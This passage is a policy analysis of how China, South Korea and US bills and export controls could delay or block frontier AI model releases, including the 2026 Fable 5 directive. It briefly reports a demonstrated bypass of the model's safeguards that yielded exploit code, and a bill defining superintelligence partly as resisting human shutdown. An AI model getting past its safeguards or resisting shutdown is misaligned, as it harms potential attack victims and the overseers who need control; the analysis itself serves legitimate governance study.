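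The pass mark also applies to all the risks combined. The standard sets a minimum of 50 test questions for each of the more political risks. If a model answered all 50 terrorism questions badly in a sample of 1,000, it would lose only 5 percent and could still pass. An official might well object to this result during the consultations, but the published pass mark wouldn't require them to.

The standard's computer security provisions require providers to audit the code they use, look for hidden backdoors in the model and watch for attempts to manipulate it through its inputs. These measures protect the model from attackers but don't test whether attackers could use it against someone else.

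### Half the tests, in Beijing

In China, the outcome of the earlier example, with half the tests unfinished after 30 days, would depend on what the missing tests covered. If a chatbot provider hadn't finished testing for political content, its file would be incomplete and it could not expect a filing number. The local office wouldn't have to prove that the chatbot was dangerous. If the office itself was slow, the company would still have to wait, because in practice it can't launch until the office responds. The burden of proof and the default rule therefore both work against the developer, whereas in the EU they work in its favor.

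A company could submit a complete file without testing its model for biological weapons risks, because the standard doesn't require those tests. Their absence would give the local office no obvious ground for holding the file back. The consultations are informal, so the office might ask for the tests anyway, but no published rule would require it to.

An outside evaluator hired by the developer would have no legal standing in either case. Its work becomes part of the developer's report, and officials make the decision. Because the same officials also regulate political speech, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the officials had held back a model for safety or political reasons.

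### New rules on AI risk

Recent Chinese rules address serious dangers more than earlier ones did, but none of those described here makes release conditional on testing for them. An October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added wording on AI. Article 20, as quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment". The government must therefore develop policy, but the article does not require developers to run any particular test. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes guidelines that call on providers to prepare for emergencies, monitor their services and respond quickly. Most of that work takes place after launch.

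The CAC and two other authorities have also issued opinions on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A mandatory security standard for agents was still unfinished in May 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the Chinese regime does not cover agents, while *Boiling the Frog* notes that agents can overlap with the generative AI services that already have to file. Both can be right. An agent offered to the public as a chatbot would have to be filed, but the tests would examine its answers more closely than its actions.

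Experts in China have called for further safeguards. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the report, and contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, among others. The recommendations are not binding, but the CAC could turn them into filing requirements fairly easily, because it has already extended the filing system from recommendation algorithms to generative AI.

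### Internal use, new versions and open weights

A laboratory in China can train a frontier model and use it internally without filing under the Interim Measures. An accident like the breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, could therefore happen before any official had seen a filing.

New versions of a filed model may also escape a full review. The standard requires companies to have a process for repeating their in-house assessment after an important update. The 2018 rules require a new report before launch when new technology causes a major change in a service's "public opinion properties", so a model that had become much better at hacking but no more persuasive might not require one. New versions do not always seem to get their own entry in the register. By November 2025, only two of its 5,822 entries were DeepSeek's, although the company had released more than two models.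 The first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made DeepSeek famous.

It is unclear whether a company must file before releasing open weights. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, and a downloadable file of weights is neither kind of interface. But Pi and colleagues say that large-model filing covers models that companies make available to other developers. A company that publishes weights will often also run a public chatbot and have to file for that, but the filing wouldn't control what people abroad do with the weights.

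### South Korea's lighter duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, addresses a concern closer to that of the American and European laws. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree and the same figure as in California. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, maintain a process for dealing with safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

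The Act doesn't require the ministry to approve those results before release. Before offering a product, a company must check whether it counts as "high-impact" AI, a category for uses such as medical care and hiring. The company makes that judgment itself and may ask the ministry to confirm it. The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. Ignoring such an order carries a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A Korean developer with half its biological tests unfinished may have breached its duty to assess risks, but it would not have to wait for an official's answer before launching the model.

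## The case for federal review before release: the bills in Congress

A South Korean developer must send its risk assessment to a ministry but can release its system without waiting for a reply. Several members of the US Congress want American developers to wait for federal review. Their bills would give the NSA, the Energy Department or the Commerce Secretary some say over a release. Anthropic and OpenAI have also proposed federal laws. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and some would give the examiner less power than their publicity suggests.

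### Aircraft and classified evidence

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argued that the government should treat frontier models much as it treats aircraft, which can't carry passengers until they have been shown to be safe. According to Turan (2026), he wrote that models should have to undergo technical testing and auditing, and that the government should have a release "blocked or reversed" if the model falls short of high safety standards. He thought voluntary disclosure was no longer adequate, because frontier models already posed real cybersecurity risks and biological risks might follow.

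The comparison between AI models and planes works well for the people at risk, who usually can't inspect either one themselves. Some never chose to use it. Fines and lawsuits can't undo a pandemic, and the maker may be racing a competitor to market.

The comparison with aviation works less well for the test, because aviation inspectors apply detailed standards that manufacturers know in advance, while AI testers have no comparable standards for the gravest risks. Amodei's plan therefore depends on someone writing the "high standards" first. He also has a commercial interest, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one, but he was asking for a power that the government could use against his own products.

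Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, makes a different argument, based on national security. In a November 17 speech reported by MeriTalk, he said that voluntary testing can't replace government review and that private testing organisations lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. An examiner may need secret information about weapons programs to judge whether a model's answer would help such a program. Khan agrees that only the government has such classified intelligence, but notes that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use it in model evaluations don't yet exist in usable form.

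Gottheimer's point about clearances is a reason for the government to do some of the testing, but it isn't by itself a reason to make testing compulsory, since the NSA can also examine models that developers submit voluntarily. The reason for compulsion is that a developer might decline testing, or might launch its model despite a warning.

The Trump administration objects that mandatory review would slow American developers and the defenders who need their models, which is why its June order disclaims any licensing requirement. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has also favoured fewer rules. His SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal regulations, and he argued that light regulation would help the US stay ahead of China. A year later, however, he was helping to negotiate a bill that would let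 the government block some models. Stan reports that Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would not cover cyberattacks, the risk for which Amodei has the best evidence.

The objection about delay is serious because developers release models often. Gottheimer's bill would require a review before a model's first release and again after each substantial modification. A developer that made six such modifications in a year and faced the maximum 60 days each time would spend 360 days under review unless the reviews overlapped. Regulators could reduce the burden by defining "substantial" narrowly, but they might then miss a small change that greatly increased a model's ability to attack networks.

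Khan also describes compulsory evaluation as a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it was becoming a frontier developer. High size thresholds would address that concern. She also considers it legitimate to want to keep "a single government censor" away from releases. How far this second concern applies depends on how much discretion the law gives the censor.

### The proposals side by side

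Members of Congress have introduced four of the eight proposals in the table as bills. The other four are a discussion draft, a Senate draft known only from press reports, and proposals from two companies. Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model, but opponents blocked it in September.

| Proposal | Examiner | Trigger | Length of review | Standard | Who decides | If time runs out | Appeal |
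|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Training with more than 10^26 operations | No limit | Take part and hand over materials; no pass mark | The developer, once it has complied | No rule | None in the bill |
| Warner bill | NSA | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk | Access at least 21 days before release | None; guidance is voluntary | The developer | Release allowed | Developer can contest registration |
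| American AI Security Act | NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities | 30 days, plus up to 30 | Carry out NSA recommendations | NSA, through its recommendations | Release allowed | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifier, for the largest developers | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Reports at least every six months; no waiting period | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Release allowed unless the Secretary has issued an order | An order can be set aside or suspended |
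| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Licensed verifier | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Continuous; no waiting period | Acceptable reduction of catastrophic risk | The developer, subject to penalties and injunctions | Release allowed | Verifier has no refusal to appeal |
| Senate draft | In dispute | Most advanced capabilities | Not reported | Model judged unsafe | Federal government | Not reported | Federal court |
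| Anthropic draft | Registered outside evaluator | Very large models from the largest developers | Regular reviews | Near-term risk above set thresholds | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release allowed unless a judge halts it | A court decides from the start |
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI | Most capable models | A fixed period, to be set by statute | None; CAISI recommends mitigations | The developer | Release allowed | Evaluator has no refusal to appeal |

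### When missing evidence could delay a release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department evaluation program and hand over code, training data, weights and other technical details on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and penalties for violations would be at least $1 million a day. The Department would test the system and give the developer a report on its risks. The bill contains no safety criteria that the system must meet, and a developer that had cooperated could release it even if the report was alarming. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) incorrectly described the bill as keeping a model off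 the market until it meets such criteria.

Under this bill, a developer's refusal to hand over evidence would clearly be enough to delay a release. If the Department asked for data on a model's biological training and the developer refused, deployment would be unlawful, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The outcome is less clear if the Department has the data but hasn't finished its tests. The bill sets no deadline and doesn't define what it means to "participate in the program". Officials could argue that a developer that launches before testing ends has stopped participating, which would allow slow testing to delay a release indefinitely. The developer would answer that it had handed over everything the Department asked for.

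Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have intended the program as a first step. Its stated purpose is to give Congress data. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including certification procedures and licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a bill that would make the NSA the examiner. Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, reported that it would require government testing of the most advanced models. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* itself would require developers to give the agency's AI Security Center access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop ways to identify which capabilities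 pose a serious risk. The bill would also let operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure test a model's effect on their own systems before public release.

Warner's penalty clause applies only to someone who has broken the access rule. The fine is at least $100,000 for each day a model is available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". For a developer that gave access on time, the guidance is not a condition of release. The developer could launch after 21 days without any guidance, and could ignore any it did receive.

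A developer that skipped the access period would be in a much worse position. The Attorney General would have to give it seven days to comply before suing, but the developer could comply only by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. The government wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous. Warner's bill is therefore much stricter about releasing a model that nobody has had the chance to examine than one that the NSA has examined badly or too slowly.

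Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, could give the examiner's conclusions more force because it generally ties deployment to the NSA's recommendations. MeriTalk reports that developers would also have to supply information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Suppose the NSA has finished 10 of 20 tests and recommends that the developer complete the biological ones before launch. If that counts as a recommendation under the Act, the unfinished tests could delay the release. The NSA would have at most 60 days to make the recommendation, because the developer could release the model once the government had missed its deadline.

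Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Officials would have to show that a system met the definition, but not that it was likely to hurt anyone. Until the agency existed, a developer couldn't end the pause by submitting better test results.

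### When the government would have to show danger

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines private verification with an emergency power. A developer would need a licensed verifier if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would have a right of access to the developer's records, staff and systems. It would send its reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, whereas an Illinois auditor reports to the company first.

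A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Because the power covers internal use, the Secretary could act against a dangerous model before its release. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, covers only systems offered to third parties.

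The Secretary would need a written finding, supported by facts, that the risk was "present or impending". For a catastrophic risk, the bill uses the same threshold as the California and Illinois laws, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Ten unfinished tests wouldn't establish a risk on that scale. The verifier would have to describe any limits on its access in its report, and a developer that withheld records could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction to enforce the access rules. A court would probably order the developer to open its files, but the bill doesn't clearly allow the court to stop the release in the meantime.

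The verifier would also use a different standard from the Secretary. It would ask whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh what remained. A model could fail that test without posing an imminent risk. If a model failed, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. Even if the verifier found the plan inadequate, the model could stay on the market. The verifier would at least have a reason to report problems, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short and it hadn't identified the problem.

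The FRONTIER Act supplies the legislative text for one part of the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also require published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

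The Senate negotiators' draft might also rely on a finding of danger, since it would let officials block unsafe models. Stan reports that the extent of officials' power was still under discussion in September. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were running the talks with Cruz. They disagreed about who should conduct the tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

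The same draft would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company that launched a scientifically capable model without testing it for biological misuse might breach that duty, whatever the tests would have found. But a breach might lead only to a penalty or a lawsuit. Missing evidence could not delay a release unless the final text connected the duty to the blocking power.

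### Anthropic's thresholds

In the autumn Anthropic shared a draft bill with members of Congress that is much more cautious than Amodei's essay. In the essay, a model that did not meet the standards could not go on sale. Under the draft, the government would have to prove a specific and very large danger. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- the risk must be foreseeable and near-term;
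- it must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- its source must be a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that its developer can no longer control.

Even if all three conditions were met, only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending it.

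If testers found that a model could help attackers shut down a regional power grid within weeks, causing $3 billion in damage, Commerce could go to court. It could not if the expected damage were $800 million and the attack would injure 40 people, even if the attack were almost certain. If the model could help someone make a chemical weapon capable of killing 500 people, the harm would be large enough, but Commerce still could not go to court unless the weapon also involved one of the three listed routes. The FRONTIER Act's definition, by comparison, includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

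A case based on biological risk could fail because of timing. A model might save a group two years of work on a pathogen and still leave it three years from a usable weapon. The model would have increased the danger, but a judge might not consider that danger near-term. And if the evaluator hadn't finished the biological tests, Commerce might have no evidence to show the judge.

Baker Botts' summary gives no minimum probability, so a 1 percent chance of $500 billion in damage might be enough, depending on what a judge considered foreseeable. A 90 percent chance of $900 million in damage would not be enough, because $900 million is below the damage threshold.

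The law firm points out that no disclosed incident at a leading AI laboratory has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power could still be useful, since the draft concerns future risk. But without such an incident, Commerce would have to rely on test results and expert forecasts, and the developer would bring its own experts.

Anthropic's draft also requires the government to go to court first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to obey an emergency order while challenging it. The reported Senate draft would likewise leave the company to challenge a decision in court. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay available until a judge ruled, which might be too late if the developer was about to publish the weights. But an administration with a political grudge would have to produce evidence before it could stop a product. Anthropic may value this protection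 more than most because it received an order in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models.

### OpenAI's evaluator

On June 2, OpenAI published the framework that Khan marked up for the Institute for Security and Technology. The framework's mandatory evaluations would begin only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, and CAISI's role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

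Publication would still be an improvement on CAISI's current silence, because a company would find it harder to release a model if everyone could read the government's warning. Khan calls the arrangement "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She thinks it would work for most risks but not for a biological attack or a loss of control, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo the harm.

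Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of the automatic permission that OpenAI proposes. Gottheimer's bill provides for one such extension, of 30 days. Khan also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers, and thinks direct government assessment might be faster and more independent. Her points favour Gottheimer's approach over the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, at least while the number of developers stays small.

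A draft from the House Science Committee (2026), dated June 16, would instead keep testing voluntary. A federal director would evaluate frontier systems through agreements with developers, much as CAISI does now.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

The dispute over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been at least as difficult as the one over testing. The Great American AI Act draft would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to DLA Piper, the preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and would not affect generally applicable laws or rules for models after deployment. But it could displace the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" those laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that preemption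 would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum that states now guarantee into a maximum.

None of those three state laws lets an examiner withhold approval, so preemption wouldn't remove an existing veto. But it could remove Illinois's compulsory audit before a federal audit was ready, and stop a state from creating a veto later. Khan worries that OpenAI's plan could leave that gap in auditing. Congress can preempt state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests that are supposed to replace them.

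Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' draft would also override some state laws. Supporters argue that one national standard would spare companies from complying with several overlapping systems. That argument is stronger if the federal law adds a check that the states lack. If Congress required only reports and private audits, it could replace the state laws without giving anyone a new power over releases.

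According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to narrow its preemption, so that it would override only state laws less strict than its own terms. The new version would also require audits and disclosure concerning recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him. States may act sooner, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

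### The next Congress and the veto

As of early December, the bills remained in committee. They will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors can then reintroduce them.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and had seen no action since, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A longer Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a title with the same headings as that bill for compulsory participation and an evaluation program. Warner's bill went to the Commerce Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. The American AI Security Act is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

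The FRONTIER Act seems to have the broadest support of the four, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Four of its original sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce, one of the two committees that received it (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft. Anthropic's bill was an early private draft in November, and the Senate negotiators had published no text when Stan described their talks in September.

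Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In January, Thune will therefore lose control of the Senate's agenda and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee, and the talks they led may not continue in the same form. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

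A bill requiring review would need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter regulation, thinks an AI bill could probably get them. If every Democrat voted for it, it would also need four Republicans. But Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto the bill. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many at present, and expects that a version weak enough to pass might not be very useful.

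Congress could instead attach a measure to a bill that a president finds hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin considers more money for CAISI the most obvious candidate. That would help examiners finish their tests, but developers could still release a model before the results were in. A review requirement would be a bigger concession for the president, who would have to accept it or veto the whole defence bill. Wiblin thinks it would probably take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face breach to change Trump's mind or produce a majority large enough to override his veto.

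## Whether US export controls already let the government stop a model

The federal government may not need a new law to take a frontier model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a 2018 export statute against two Anthropic models, and customers everywhere lost access to them for 18 days. The department acted after the models were released and claimed they were dangerous. It is much less clear that it could use the same statute to hold back a model because examiners hadn't finished testing it.

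### The Fable 5 directive

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block many requests about hacking and biology, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to defend software. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

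At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American citizens, whom the directive didn't bar from using them.

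Lutnick wrote in the letter that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, but he didn't set out the evidence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises a fuller account of the government's position from David Sacks. In this account, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks described the result of the bypass as an operable cyber weapon and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

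Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, the company added that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which its first statement had left out. It said that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

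Both sides therefore agreed that someone had got past a safeguard, but disagreed about how much this would help an attacker. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most useful evidence on that point, because restricting Fable protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But the comparison comes from the company itself and covers only what was in Amazon's report. Officials might have feared that the method would work for more dangerous requests, but they published no evidence that it did.

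The government's motives were harder to judge because of its relations with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, celebrated the directive, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking abilities. This does not prove that the security concern was a pretext, but published criteria would have let outsiders check whether Commerce was treating Anthropic like other companies.

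### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On June 26 Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick left the restriction on Fable 5 in place (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). For a few days, vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public. That makes sense if the government cared mainly about who had access.

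Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had added a safeguard that, by its own measurements, blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The safeguard also made Fable refuse harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that opinion of the old safeguards too, it is hard to reconcile with the decision to restrict the model.

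The government attached conditions. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of June 30 lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

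Anthropic also announced that it would give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. If it refused to do this for its next model, Commerce might call the refusal a breach and restore the controls, so a government examiner now has more leverage over Anthropic than over a developer that has made no such commitments. But Commerce would still need a ground in export law, and a broken promise isn't obviously one.

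After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". That wording describes a licensing process, although Trump's order of June 2 had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

### How an export law reached users in the United States

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually puts an item on a public list and specifies which destinations require a licence. In January 2025, a Biden administration rule added the weights of some advanced models to the list, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. BIS formally removed that entry in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls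 In The Cloud* (2026).

BIS can require a licence without a listing by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular transaction now requires one. The letter takes effect without the public notice and comment that often precede a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern specific customers, but Lutnick's covered every foreign national in the world.

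The directive reached people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. The law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. If an American company shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, it has legally exported them to India. The rule doesn't apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

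Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first, section 4817 of the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the section against every foreign person regardless of country. Commerce could answer that people can hide their location online, so a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade.

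Four members of the House, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18. The questions, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), covered whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817, which tests supported the decision, who had carried them out, and whether the department had judged other models by the same standard. The members also asked what would persuade the department to lift the restriction. Under a well-drafted statute for reviewing models, a developer would know most of the answers before submitting anything.

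### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

A person in Canada who used Fable sent it a prompt and received an answer, but the weights stayed on the servers that ran the model. Whether anything was exported depends on what the law treats as the thing supplied.

| What someone receives | Argument that it is an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer at the developer receives the weights | The weights are technology, so releasing them is a deemed export | BIS has removed weights from its list, so it would need a letter or a new listing |
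| A foreign user receives an answer that helps build a tool for cyberattacks | The answer may be information needed to develop a controlled item | Lutnick's letter named no such item |
| A foreign user receives any other answer | Access to the model is itself a release of the model | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |
| An American citizen at home receives an answer | None | Nothing goes abroad or to a foreign person |

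The legal case is strongest for controlling the weights, but a control on weights alone would affect almost no customers. It would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that those employees may include the researchers who would have to fix the safeguards.

The government could instead focus on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so instructions for making a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but ordinary answers such as recipes would not. To justify cutting off all access, Commerce would have to argue that Fable's safeguards were too unreliable to separate the two kinds of answer. The legal question would then depend on the factual dispute between Sacks and Anthropic, and a finding that the safeguards worked would make a total ban hard to defend.

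Commerce's other argument is that access can amount to a transfer of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. BIS also said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation would not turn every conversation with a chatbot into an export.

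BIS's past advice is the strongest evidence against the directive. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that Commerce lacked the power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt about what existing law covers.

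Anthropic might also rely on an exception for software that has already been widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review calls this plausible, but it is hard to argue that Anthropic has disseminated the model to users while also making the company's better argument, that users never receive it. The exception could matter more for a developer that lets anyone download its model's weights.

BIS took a broader view of remote access in a chip rule that took effect on November 19 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Companies now need a licence to send certain advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority and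 notes that the bureau had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, which was still only a bill.

The rule gives Commerce a precedent for controlling a remote service, but it applies to American chips that have gone abroad, whereas Fable's users did not receive its weights. The rule also left BIS without a listing for model weights. BIS could publish a general control on models in a temporary category that Mayer Brown describes. Developers would then know the threshold in advance. They now learn that a model needs a licence when a letter arrives.

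### Whether a court could review the directive

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued. Legion, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to strike down the directive. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). No ruling seems to have been reported by early December.

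Legion faces a difficult case however strong its argument is. People usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside decisions that are arbitrary or lack support in the evidence. Congress exempted most export control decisions from that law. A court can still hear constitutional claims and claims that the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers by restricting exports to it over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington required the company to show a clear violation of the statute and refused to suspend the restriction.

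Under that standard, Legion could argue that remote access is not an export, because that question concerns the limits of Commerce's power. It would probably fail if it argued that one narrow bypass was too little evidence for a worldwide ban, since the court would have to reweigh the department's judgment about risk. In an ordinary challenge to an agency decision, the thin evidence might have been the company's best point.

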